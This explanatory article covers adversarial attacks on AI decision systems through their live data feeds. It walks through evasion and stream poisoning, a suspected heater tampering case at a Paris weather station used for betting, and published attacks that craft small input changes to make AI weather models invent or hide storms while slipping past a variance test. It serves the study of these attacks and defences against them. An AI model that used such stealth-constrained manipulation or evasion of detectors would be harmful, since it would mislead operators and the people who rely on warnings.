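# Adversarial manipulation of the data streams that feed AI decision systems

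## How a decision system depends on its data stream, and what an adversary can do with it

An AI decision system is software that turns incoming data into an action, or into advice that people act on. Examples are the controller of a floodgate, a program that trades shares on the news, and a language-model assistant that looks up web pages before it answers. All of them depend on a data stream, or feed, which is data that keeps arriving while the system runs, such as sensor readings, messages, prices or web pages. The feed is usually the system's only source of current information about the world. Someone who can put false values into it, or who finds small changes to true values that cause the model to make errors, can make the system act wrongly without changing its code.

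Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. It began in 2004, when two groups showed that spammers could get past the simple linear filters of the time. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and, independently, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted 2017) introduced ways to search for misleading inputs automatically. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) cut the search to a single step. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, sets out a common vocabulary for the field.

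### From a reading to an action

One example is a river gauge that helps control a floodgate. A pressure sensor under the water produces a voltage, and a small computer on the bank converts it into a water level once a minute. A radio link sends the level to a server, which may well belong to a government agency rather than the gate's operator. Software on the server checks whether the level is physically possible, whether it has risen faster than a river can rise, and whether it roughly agrees with the next gauge upstream. If the level passes these checks, a model combines it with readings from other gauges and a rainfall forecast to compute a flood risk. Above a certain risk, the system opens the gate, the water falls, and the gauge measures the lower level. This makes the system a feedback loop, in which outputs affect later inputs.

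An outsider can write to this path in more places than one might expect.

| Point on the path | What an outsider could change there |
|---|---|
| The water around the sensor | The physical quantity itself, at that one spot |
| The sensor and its computer | The calibration, the clock or the reported number |
| The radio link | The message: replace it, delay it, or send an old one again |
| The agency's server | Current values and the stored history |
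| The data for retraining | The examples from which the operator updates the model |

Together these points form the attack surface. False data injection means putting fabricated or altered values into a feed at any of them. An adversary could also break into the gate's computer and rewrite the software, but Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity, which has its own taxonomies.

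The checks do limit the adversary, because a false value has to stay within what they tolerate. A level of 40 metres would fail at once. This is called the stealth constraint, and much of the technical literature is about how much damage an adversary can do within it. Another defence is provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who has changed it. If the bank-side computer signs each reading cryptographically, a forged radio message fails verification. But a signature does nothing against a person who disturbs the water next to the sensor, because the gauge then signs an accurate measurement of the disturbed water.

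### Changing the input or changing the model

A model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the current input and θ is the parameters, the numbers learned in training. An adversary can target either x or θ.

Input manipulation, which the technical literature calls evasion, changes x and leaves θ alone. The trained model works as its builders intended, but its output for the altered input is wrong. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input is called a perturbation. Once the false input stops, the system goes back to normal, but whatever it did in the meantime is not undone. Data poisoning corrupts data that a system learns from or stores. If the system learns from the corrupted data, θ changes, and the errors continue after the adversary has left and may affect inputs that nobody has tampered with. Corrupted data that the system stores and consults later, such as an assistant's saved notes,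 has a similar lasting effect even though θ stays the same.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish evasion, which happens at deployment, from poisoning, which happens during training. The distinction is less clear in live systems, because their inputs are often used later as training data. In an industrial example from their taxonomy, plant operators retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation because signals shift slowly as equipment ages. An adversary who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to accept them, and a later attack with the same signals goes undetected.

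The taxonomy also sorts attacks by aim. An integrity violation makes a system produce the outputs the adversary wants, an availability breakdown makes it useless to everyone else, and a privacy compromise extracts information. Adversaries mostly use false data for the first two. These can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an integrity violation also causes a loss of service if the operator stops trusting the feed and switches it off.

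### What the adversary needs

Three resources matter: knowledge of the feeds, write access to at least one of them, and a way to search for changes that work.

Adversaries differ in how much they know about the model they attack. With white-box access, the adversary knows the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters. With black-box access, the adversary can only observe the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and describe white-box analysis mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. If a decision system runs on a live feed, the adversary may also know which gauges, websites or news wires it reads, because some operators publish this.

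Write access determines which components of x the adversary can change and by how much. Biggio and colleagues express this limit as a maximum distance d_max between the original input and the altered one, and stress that the right measure of distance depends on the application. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message no longer advertises the product. Features in real data also depend on each other, so changing one forces changes in others. A false river level, for instance, has to be consistent with the rainfall.

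The search is an optimisation problem. Many classifiers compute a score g(x) and raise an alarm when it is above zero. The adversary starts from the input x⁰ that would raise the alarm and looks for

x* = the x with the lowest g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

An adversary with white-box access can do this mechanically. They compute the gradient to find the direction in which the score falls fastest, take a small step that way, and pull the result back to the limit if it lies further than d_max from the start. They repeat these steps until the score stops falling. An adversary without such access can collect similar data, train a copy of the model on it, and run the same procedure on the copy. This works better if the real system labels the data for the copy. Biggio and colleagues noticed that the search can reach inputs unlike anything in the training data, which the copy and the original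 may score differently. They added a second term that steers the search towards regions with many legitimate examples. This also makes the altered input look more normal, which helps with the stealth constraint, though the attack may need more changes to succeed.

Instead of using a copy of the model, an adversary can submit variants to the real system and watch either its numerical score or just its final decision. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to a public web service, but they are a lot for a floodgate, where every trial goes through the real feed and leaves a trace. Using a copy is therefore more plausible for a floodgate.

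Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. The sample is biased, because a well-optimised page would have fooled the detector with high confidence and so would not have been marked as uncertain. Every attack requires write access, but even this biased sample suggests that the search is the most dispensable of the three resources.

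### Four kinds of instability

A false value does limited harm if the system responds in proportion to it. The dangerous cases involve instability, where a small change in input causes a large, growing or lasting change in output. Instability can arise in four ways.

A steep response is the simplest. For a perturbation r, the steepness is the change in output divided by the change in input:

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ / ‖r‖.

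If the ratio of output change to input change never exceeds L, a perturbation of size ‖r‖ can move the output by at most L‖r‖. Multiplying the limits of a network's layers gives an upper limit for the whole network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* gives limits between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and their product is roughly 790,000. A low limit would guarantee that small perturbations are harmless, but a limit this high provides no such guarantee and doesn't show that they are harmful.

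Goodfellow and colleagues showed one way that small input changes can greatly alter the output of even a very simple model. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an adversary can shift every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the shifts then push the score in the same direction, moving it by εmn. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the score moves by 10. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving it by about 0.1.

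Experiments show this difference between chosen and random errors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports that 51% of handwritten digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Deliberate distortions about one sixteenth as large reduced that to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues took a model that told threes from sevens with 1.6% errors and raised its error rate to 99%. They shifted pixels by a quarter of their range, which is not tiny, but people could still read the digits. A system that copes well with noisy sensors may therefore have no protection against someone who chooses the errors in its feed. Training on noisy data hardly helped in Goodfellow's experiments, and one network's error rate on altered digits stayed between 86% and 90%. Training on the altered digits themselves lowered it from 89.4% to 17.9%.

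Researchers dispute whether the same sum explains the weakness of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports contrary measurements, in which the networks deviated considerably from linear behavior even within small perturbations, and more in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The attack works either way, so the explanation matters mostly to people who hope to design networks without the weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of effort.

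The next kind of instability is a threshold that flips. Here the score may respond gently, but the decision jumps. If the gate opens at a risk of 0.70, then 0.699 and 0.701 lead to opposite actions. For a linear score w·x with the threshold at zero, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change that turns the decision around:

x′ = x − 2|w·x| · sign(w·x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁,

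where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Putting x′ into the score gives exactly −w·x. With a score of 0.5 and weights that add up to 100, each input has to move by only 0.01. The required change shrinks as the score approaches the threshold, so an adversary on a live feed can simply wait for a day when the river is nearly high enough. Biggio and colleagues add that a careful adversary will not stop just past the line, since the operator could undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly.

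Growth through a feedback loop needs time instead of precision. Suppose each pass through the loop multiplies an existing error e by λ:

eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ, so that after t steps the error is λᵗe₀.

If the absolute value of λ is above 1, any error grows. At λ = 1.1, an error of one centimetre becomes almost ten after 24 steps and more than a metre after 50. At λ = −1.1, the error grows just as fast but changes sign at every step, so the gate swings between too far open and too far shut. If the absolute value is below 1, the error from a single disturbance dies out, and engineers call the loop stable. But if the adversary adds the same false amount d at every step, the error in a stable loop settles at d/(1 − λ), which is ten times d for λ = 0.9.

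λ describes the whole loop, including the river and the gate, so nobody can read it off the model alone. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, made a related point in February 2026 about AI agents that sense, plan and act in a continuous cycle: limits on a single input cannot describe attacks that an adversary spreads over many steps, with misperceptions carried forward through the agent's memory and plans. They present attacks on an agent's reasoning and goals as hypotheses that follow from how agents are built, and note that standard benchmarks for testing them do not exist. For simple control loops the mathematics is old and secure. For language-model agents the analogy is reasonable, but no one has a λ to put into it.

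Drift through learning is the slowest of the four. A system that learns continuously updates its parameters on each new item:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ),

where ℓ measures the model's error on the item and η sets the size of the step. The plainest example is a running average. Say the gauge software keeps an average of the "normal" level, moves it 1% of the way towards each new reading, and rejects any reading more than 5 centimetres above it. An adversary who controls the gauge always reports the average plus 4. Every reading passes, and each one lifts the average by 0.04 centimetres. After 1,000 readings, less than 17 hours at one a minute, "normal" is 40 centimetres too high. If true readings make up half of the stream, they pull the average back, and it gets stuck about 4 centimetres too high. How much of a stream the adversary controls can therefore matter more than how cleverly they alter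 it.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, observed that most earlier work on poisoning assumed a fixed training set rather than a stream. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated poisoning a stream as a control problem, in which the attacker replans at each item without knowing the future items or the process that generates them. In their experiments, such attacks came close to the best possible. Poisoning a stream seems harder than poisoning a fixed set because the attacker has to anticipate both the coming data and how the model will change in response to the poison already sent, as *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) describes.

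### Why live feeds widen the attack surface

Steepness and thresholds can also cause problems for a model that sorts a fixed collection of photographs. A live feed adds to them, partly because it has many owners. The floodgate depends on a gauge agency, a radio network and a weather service, and its operator cannot inspect the security of any of them. There is also little time to check the readings. A person could phone the gauge keeper about one odd reading, but not about one every minute, so the checks have to be quick and automatic. Such checks follow fixed rules, which an adversary can study.

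Testing also becomes less reliable. Evaluators usually hold back part of the data and count a model's errors on it, which assumes that future data will resemble past data. Biggio and colleagues point out that an adversary deliberately breaks this assumption. No fixed test set can represent a live system's future inputs, because some of them will be reactions to the system. Rando and colleagues write that the notion of a held-out test set "no longer really exists" for language models, since their training data is so vast and repetitive that it may already contain test material. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version.

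Finally, the system acts by itself, so a wrong label at the gate moves water before anyone has looked at it. Human approval helps only if the person can check the gauge reading against another source. Someone who sees only the same false reading will probably approve the system's decision.

### The arithmetic of many feeds

Each feed added to a decision system gives it more information but also gives an adversary another way to manipulate it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system reads 20 feeds and an adversary has a 2% chance of gaining control of each, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 stay clean is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that the adversary controls at least one is about 33%. If a single false feed is enough to trigger the system's action, reading 20 feeds instead of one raises the adversary's chance of being able to trigger it from 2% to about 33%.

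Redundancy turns the sum around. Let three sensors measure the same level, and let the system accept a value only if two of them agree on it. The adversary now needs at least two of the three:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%, which is 17 times better than a single sensor.

Both results assume that the sources are compromised independently. If three gauges report through the same transmitter, an adversary who takes it over can falsify all three readings. If the transmitter is as vulnerable as a single gauge, the overall risk is back at 2% or more. Even if the transmitter has only a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the overall risk rises from 0.12% to about 0.62%, and most of it comes from the transmitter. A flaw in software that all three gauges run can likewise expose them all at once. If the 20 feeds all come through one supplier with a 2% risk, the chance of any compromise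 falls from 33% to 2%, but a compromise then makes all 20 feeds false together, leaving no accurate feed to check them against.

Having several models judge the same input may not provide much independence, because a change that fools one model can also fool another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* describes networks trained on separate halves of a set of digits. Perturbations computed for one network and then somewhat enlarged produced a 43% error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. At their original size, the perturbations produced an error rate of only 5.9%, so the transfer was far from perfect.

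Recent models are still vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered eight well-known news photographs so that a commercial model would judge the events in them to be fake, using only publicly available image models for the computation. They showed each picture to six models from different companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, five times each. The average success rate ranged from 37.5% to 100% across the models, and seven of the eight pictures fooled every model at least once. Counting one success in five tries is generous to the attacker, and a majority vote would have defeated the attack on some of the pictures. But four of the six models failed more than half the time on the same eight files, and the attacker needed no access to any model's internals. A system that checks one picture with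 several models therefore still depends on a single feed.

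## Weather forecasts: a heated thermometer in Paris and forged satellite readings

Polymarket, an American website for betting on future events, ran a daily bet on the highest temperature in Paris. It took the result from a single weather station run by Météo-France, the French weather service, at Charles de Gaulle airport. On two evenings in April 2026, the station's temperature reading jumped by several degrees for a few minutes, and people who had bet on an unlikely maximum won thousands of dollars.

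### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

The first jump came on 6 April. The reading was around 18 °C that afternoon, rose suddenly to 22 °C at about 7 p.m. and then dropped back, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. One Polymarket user won $14,000.

The second jump, on 15 April, is better documented. The temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9 °C before it climbed to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. The Straits Times reported in *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* that one trader won more than $21,000 by betting that the day's maximum would not be 18 °C. Together the two contracts drew about $1.4 million in bets, each with more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature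 contract that month.

An automatic rule, with no AI involved, settled the bets by the day's highest reading, and it was easy to exploit. By evening the maximum is normally known, so a bet on a higher one costs very little. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *Polymarket* (2026), reported that the analysis firm Bubblemaps had found a trader who bought shortly before the second jump and earned 180 times the stake, a rate that turns about $120 into more than $21,000. A brief spike can also set the maximum for the whole day. On 15 April, five extra degrees for 12 minutes raised the maximum by 3.1 °C, but a spike of that size and length raises a day's average by only 0.04 °C.

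Members of Infoclimat, a French non-profit association, quickly noticed both jumps and alerted Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches the airport station closely because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically in certain weather. No neighbouring station had recorded a similar rise. Hallali thought someone had probably held a heating device near the sensor, which would also fit the drop in humidity. People on Infoclimat's forum guessed it was a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed that.

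Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. Météo-France told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. Under French law the offence carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. In mid-May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described the case as potential sabotage, and no arrest or official finding appears to have become public since. France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but as a measure against illegal betting, according to Lellouche (2026), in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*. Tampering therefore remains a suspicion. There is strong evidence that the readings did not reflect the weather but little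 evidence about who caused them, since a large win on a new account is suspicious but does not prove that its owner went near the sensor.

On 19 April Polymarket switched the Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget, another airport. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket did not announce the change or reverse the payouts, and that critics thought the switch pointless because the bets still depended on one data provider. The critics have a point, and signing the readings would not help either, as with the river gauge. Using the median reading from three stations would have filtered out a jump at one of them.

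### How forecasters combine their instruments

To compute tomorrow's weather, forecasting centres need to know the state of the whole atmosphere today, but their instruments are unevenly scattered and all make errors. The centres therefore merge the readings through data assimilation, a more elaborate procedure than taking a middle value. It produces one consistent picture of the atmosphere as a grid of points around the globe, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at each point.

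The procedure balances two kinds of error. Observation error is the gap between the estimate and what nearby instruments measured. Background error is the gap between the estimate and a short-range forecast from earlier data. Take a single temperature, for which the short-range forecast gives b and a station reports y, with typical errors σ_b and σ_o. The best estimate x is the value that minimises

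(x − b)² / σ_b² + (x − y)² / σ_o²,

which works out as

x = (σ_o² b + σ_b² y) / (σ_o² + σ_b²).

If the forecast is 18 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and the station reports 22 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, the estimate is 18.8 °C, only a fifth of the way from the forecast to the reading. Real systems make this calculation for millions of values together. They also run quality checks that compare each reading with its neighbours, with earlier readings and with the best estimate. A heater next to one thermometer would hardly disturb a global forecast. But assimilation has to tolerate small errors everywhere, because every instrument makes them, so an adversary who keeps the changes small enough can pass them off as ordinary errors.

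Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data, so thermometers on the ground are a minor source. A satellite in polar orbit scans the entire surface of the Earth about every 12 hours. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) counts roughly 100 weather satellites that feed the assimilation system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Many countries operate them, including some with conflicting interests. In 2014, intruders reached part of this supply chain when they compromised four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and temporarily disrupted its satellite imagery, according to *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025). An interruption like this is easier to notice than data that keeps arriving with slightly wrong values.

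### How GenCast turns noise into a forecast

Traditional weather models simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models learn from decades of past weather instead, and can produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. Google's GenCast was the best of these AI models when Imgrund and colleagues chose it as their target. It takes the two most recent global weather states, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours later. At the resolution the researchers used, each state has 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values.

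GenCast is a diffusion model, the same type of model that many image generators use. It starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step:

Zᵢ₊₁ = d(Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ, Zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁).

Here Xₜ₋₁ and Xₜ are the two known states, Zᵢ is the current draft of the next state, and σᵢ is the amount of noise still in the draft. The network d uses the known states as a guide to reduce the noise from σᵢ to σᵢ₊₁. After 40 steps, the draft has become the forecast for 12 hours ahead. GenCast then treats this forecast as the newest known state and starts again, so four rounds give a forecast for two days ahead. A different random start gives a somewhat different forecast, and forecasters run the model several times to get an ensemble, a set of forecasts that indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

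Each round of the forecast builds on the last, so a small error in the starting state can grow. The real atmosphere also amplifies small differences, and a good model has to reproduce that sensitivity. This makes it hard to say how much of an attack's success comes from a flaw in the model and how much from the atmosphere's own sensitivity.

In 2025 Imgrund and colleagues described ECMWF and NOAA as preparing to adopt AI models. Both now run them operationally. ECMWF has issued forecasts from its own model, AIFS, since February 2025, and NOAA introduced AI models based on Google's GraphCast in December 2025. Both centres still run their physics-based models as well.

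### Searching for a false storm

Imgrund and colleagues assume an adversary who can falsify the data from one polar-orbiting satellite. A hacker might do this through a ground station or the radio link, or a state could doctor the data from its own satellite. They also assume the adversary has white-box access to the forecasting model, which is more plausible for weather than for most other fields because the developers of leading models usually publish them in full.

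The adversary wants a particular false forecast for a particular region, and has to find changes δ to the two starting states that produce it. These changes must pass for ordinary measurement error. The paper turns this stealth constraint into two conditions: for each variable v, such as temperature, the changes average out to zero, and their standard deviation stays within a limit ε. The problem is then to

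minimise A( f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁) ), subject to mean(δ_v) = 0 and sd(δ_v) ≤ ε for every v,

where f is the whole forecasting procedure and A measures how far the forecast is from the one the adversary wants. To invent a storm over London, for instance, A can be the lowest wind speed between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east, with a minus sign in front. Minimising A then means raising the wind everywhere in that area. Other choices of region and variable give a heat wave or hide a rainstorm. Earlier attacks on forecasts of electricity load and wind power pursued one goal in one region each, whereas this method works for any place on the globe.

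An adversary with white-box access would normally follow the gradient of A. With GenCast this takes too much computation, because a two-day forecast consists of four rounds of 40 steps, and the calculation would have to run backwards through all 160 passes of a large network. Previous attacks on diffusion models instead picked one noise level at random and jumped from there to the finished result. This works poorly for weather, because the gradient varies wildly with the level picked. At a low noise level the draft is nearly complete and the starting states can no longer change it much, while at a high level they can change it a great deal.

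Imgrund and colleagues divide the range of noise levels into n intervals, draw one level from each and denoise through them in order. With n = 2, as in their experiments, the two-day forecast needs 8 passes instead of 160, and every gradient reflects both a high and a low noise level. They repeat the optimisation step 50 times with fresh random draws, so the changes do not depend on a single draw. When they used the single-level shortcut instead, the attack's effect fell to 72% of its former size for temperature, 59% for wind and 34% for rain.

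After every step, a projection brings the changes back within the limits:

Π(δ) = (δ − μ_v) · min(ε, σ_v) / σ_v,

where μ_v and σ_v are the current mean and standard deviation of the changes to variable v. Subtracting μ_v restores the average of zero. If the changes are twice as large as ε allows, the fraction halves all of them.

This limit applies to a variable's changes across the whole globe, not to each point separately. An adversary who left 99% of the points alone could change the values at the remaining 1% by ten times ε.

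### What a little noise did to the forecast

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 largest population centres and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the data two days before the target time and tried to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature and rainfall separately, at five levels of permitted noise, for a total of 1,500 attacks. They counted a forecast as extreme if it differed from the normal value for the place and season by more than a fixed amount, derived from the most unusual 1% of yearly records.

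| What the attack raised | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average increase at the 0.25% limit | Chance that a variance test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The experiments allowed changes to the whole grid and limited the added noise relative to the background error, the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the assimilated state. If the background error of a temperature is 1 °C, a limit of 0.25% permits typical changes of 0.0025 °C. The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which can easily be misread as altering only one value in a thousand.

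Even this definition is slightly ambiguous, because the paper also refers to an "increase in noise". If the total noise may grow by 0.25%, the changes could reach about 7% of the background error, or 0.07 °C in the example, because independent errors add as squares. That is still tiny, but it is 28 times as much, and the results of the variance test seem to fit this reading better.

The limit is meant to represent the influence of a single satellite. The system has about 100 satellites, so each accounts on average for about 1% of the total observation error. The authors set the limit at a quarter of that, relative to the usually smaller background error. This is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but nobody has measured how much one satellite can change the grid.

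The increases in the table are huge. An extra 30.7 m/s of wind, averaged over 12 hours, is 111 km/h, which is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. A real adversary would probably want a smaller change, because a forecaster who saw tomorrow's temperature rise by 25 °C between two runs of the model would suspect an error, whatever the input data looked like. The first column matters more because it shows that the attack needed a third or less of the permitted noise to produce an extreme but believable forecast. Two older attack methods never produced such a forecast for wind or rain within the noise limit.

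The team also tried to hide real disasters, using the full 0.25% two and a half days before the peak. Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020, and GenCast predicted the rain correctly from the original data. With the altered data, the rain disappeared from the forecast for the target region. The forecast's intermediate steps looked natural, with the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land.

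The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave targeted only the eastern part, but it also removed the extreme temperatures from neighbouring areas. Because the attack was designed to produce the lowest possible temperature, the forecast showed an implausible 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. Setting a target temperature would probably avoid this.

The third test used Hurricane Katrina, which struck near New Orleans in 2005. The objective was to lower the wind at the true landfall and raise it elsewhere. The forecast track moved accordingly, and so did the centre of low pressure, although the objective covered only wind. These three cases show that an attack can hide or move a storm in GenCast's forecasts, but because they were hand-picked, they do not give a success rate that can be compared with the results from the 100 random sites.

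### Hard to detect, but by which test?

Imgrund and colleagues favored the defender in their detection experiment by assuming that the natural errors have a constant variance and that the defender knows it exactly, which is never true in practice. The defender uses a chi-square test to check whether the grid contains more variance than it should. Even so, the test would catch only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature, and almost none on rain. It would catch over 95% of the attacks by the two older methods, except for one method's temperature attacks, of which it would catch 46%.

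The paper concludes from this that statistical detection is not a viable defence. That goes too far, because the test measures only the total amount of noise and ignores its pattern. Unlike random noise, the optimised changes are arranged to push the forecast in one direction, and they may be concentrated in certain places. They also don't have to respect the physical relationships between wind, pressure and temperature, and the paper concedes that physical inconsistencies could reveal an attack. Natural measurements also deviate slightly from these relationships, so a physical check would raise false alarms too, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

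### From a changed grid to a forged satellite reading

An adversary needs the model's parameters to carry out the attack. If a centre kept its model secret, the adversary would have to learn from its published forecasts. At one forecast every 12 hours, a modest black-box attack of 1,000 queries would take 500 days. The adversary could train a copy of the model on past forecasts, but this would also take a long time because they cannot choose the inputs.

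A more serious problem is that the experiments changed the assimilated state directly, while an adversary can only change readings before assimilation. The adversary would have to work out which false readings from one satellite produce the required pattern after the system has blended them with data from all the other satellites and with the previous forecast. The paper argues that its tight noise limit makes up for this, but the limit only controls how large the changes are. The experiments don't show whether one satellite can produce the right changes in every variable and at every height.

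This gap may close as developers build models that forecast directly from raw observations, such as ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP. If such a model replaced assimilation, an adversary with white-box access could compute the gradient for each reading.

An adversary would also have to keep altering the data until people had acted on the forecast, risking discovery each time. Centres issue new forecasts frequently, so a false storm for Friday that appeared in Wednesday's forecast would vanish from Thursday's if the new data were clean. But assimilation carries old information forward through the background forecast, so smaller changes over a longer period might add up. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

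Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Because the question about assimilation is still open, the evidence supports only a weaker recommendation, that AI models should not be the only basis for warnings. The paper convincingly demonstrates the attack against GenCast, but demonstrating it against a weather service would require another difficult step.

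### Storms that would not move

Two other studies attacked different models and found limits on what an adversary can make a forecast show. Arif and colleagues tested their method, WAAPO, on FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) presents Cyc-Attack, which targets the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. Both studies assume white-box access to the weather model and, like the GenCast study, start from the finished grid.

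| | WAAPO | Cyc-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model | FourCastNet | GraphCast |
| Aim | A chosen temperature field | A chosen cyclone track |
| Limits on the changes | Selected variables or regions, smooth transitions | At most 3 standard deviations for any value |
| Where it fell short | Regional attack did not match its target | Distant tracks failed |

WAAPO uses a mask to confine its changes to chosen variables and a chosen region. Its objective also penalises unrealistically high values and abrupt transitions between neighbouring points. Without the penalty on abrupt transitions, the changes formed a visible patch on the map. In the test, the attack tried to make the model's 24-hour forecast resemble the weather five days ahead. Changing only the temperature near the ground brought the forecast close to this target. When Arif and colleagues confined the changes to part of South America,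 the forecast there changed, but its temperatures did not resemble the target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing in information from neighbouring regions.

They also compare the size of their changes with random noise that FourCastNet is known to withstand. They report that the changes were 0.565 times the size of this noise in the temperature attack and 0.105 times in the regional one. The comparison is a little misleading because it spreads the changes over all 20 variables and the whole globe, although each attack altered only one variable. Within that variable, the changes in the temperature attack were about 2.5 times as large as the noise (0.565 × √20). The same calculation for the regional attack, which touched about 6% of the grid points, gives about twice the noise where the changes were made. The direction of the changes still matters more than their size,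 as in earlier research on handwritten digits.

Cyc-Attack adds another program to the chain. GraphCast, also from Google, produces a forecast, and a program called TempestExtremes searches it for cyclones by finding points of low pressure with a warm core and linking them into tracks by fixed rules. These rules have no gradient, so Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the program and computed the gradient on the imitation. Because cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of the map at any moment, a network trained to mark their exact points also marks false cyclones all over the globe. Deng and colleagues therefore trained theirs on a soft disc around each storm.

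They tested attacks at two points. Altering GraphCast's finished forecast on its way to the tracking program gives an adversary a lot of freedom, and it produced 75% of the desired tracks for ten major storms. Altering only the two initial states, as in the GenCast study, produced 65%. A track counted as a success if at least half of its points were within 2 degrees, or about 220 kilometres, of the desired position at the right time.

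In a test on Hurricane Zeta of 2020, the attack failed when the false track was too far from the original. Deng and colleagues chose four false tracks at different average distances from the original one and altered the initial states to produce them. At 755 kilometres, the original storm disappeared from the forecast, but no storm appeared on the false track. At 480 kilometres, a storm followed the beginning of the false track and then went elsewhere. At 240 and 180 kilometres, the attack succeeded by the definition above, but that definition tolerates errors of about 220 kilometres, so success doesn't necessarily mean that the storm followed the false track closely.

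Deng and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. The necessary changes may exceed the permitted size, or GraphCast may be unable to produce such a forecast from any permitted starting state, because two initial states have to determine 38 further steps. Erasing Zeta worked where moving it far away did not, which is bad news for defenders because a missing warning can lead to more deaths than a false one. The failures occurred despite a generous limit of three standard deviations, far more than the 0.25% in the GenCast study, and some altered values, for the height of pressure levels, fell outside the range in the comparison data. The two studies differ in model, time span and target, so their limits can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that a believable false track nine days ahead is much harder to produce than a false extreme at one place two days ahead.

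### Defences and their blind spots

The obvious safeguard is a second forecast from a physics-based model. In the version that Imgrund and colleagues discuss, a centre runs it whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. This can expose an invented storm, but if the attack has removed a cyclone from the AI forecast, nobody orders the check. A centre that runs both models all the time, as ECMWF and NOAA do, would at least see the two disagree. It would still have to decide which one is right, and it could not simply trust the physics-based model, because AI models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately. Both models may also start from the same corrupted data, though changes tuned to one model need not mislead the other.

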